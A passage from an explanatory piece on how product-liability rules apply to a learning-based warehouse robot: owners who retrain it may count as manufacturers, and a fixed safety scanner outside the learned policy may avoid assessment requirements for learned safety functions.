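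The answer may change if the warehouse's owner uses its own recordings to retrain the robot. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as a manufacturer. An owner that uploads a few hundred demonstrations could therefore become liable without expecting to, and the two companies would probably argue over whose data caused the robot to cut the corner.

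The manufacturer can avoid some of these problems by letting the policy choose the route and having a fixed scanner stop the robot when necessary. The safety function is then no longer learned, so the requirement for independent assessment of learned safety functions shouldn't apply. The scanner still has to detect people from far enough away. If its range is only a metre, the trained robot will injure workers for the same reason as the scripted one.
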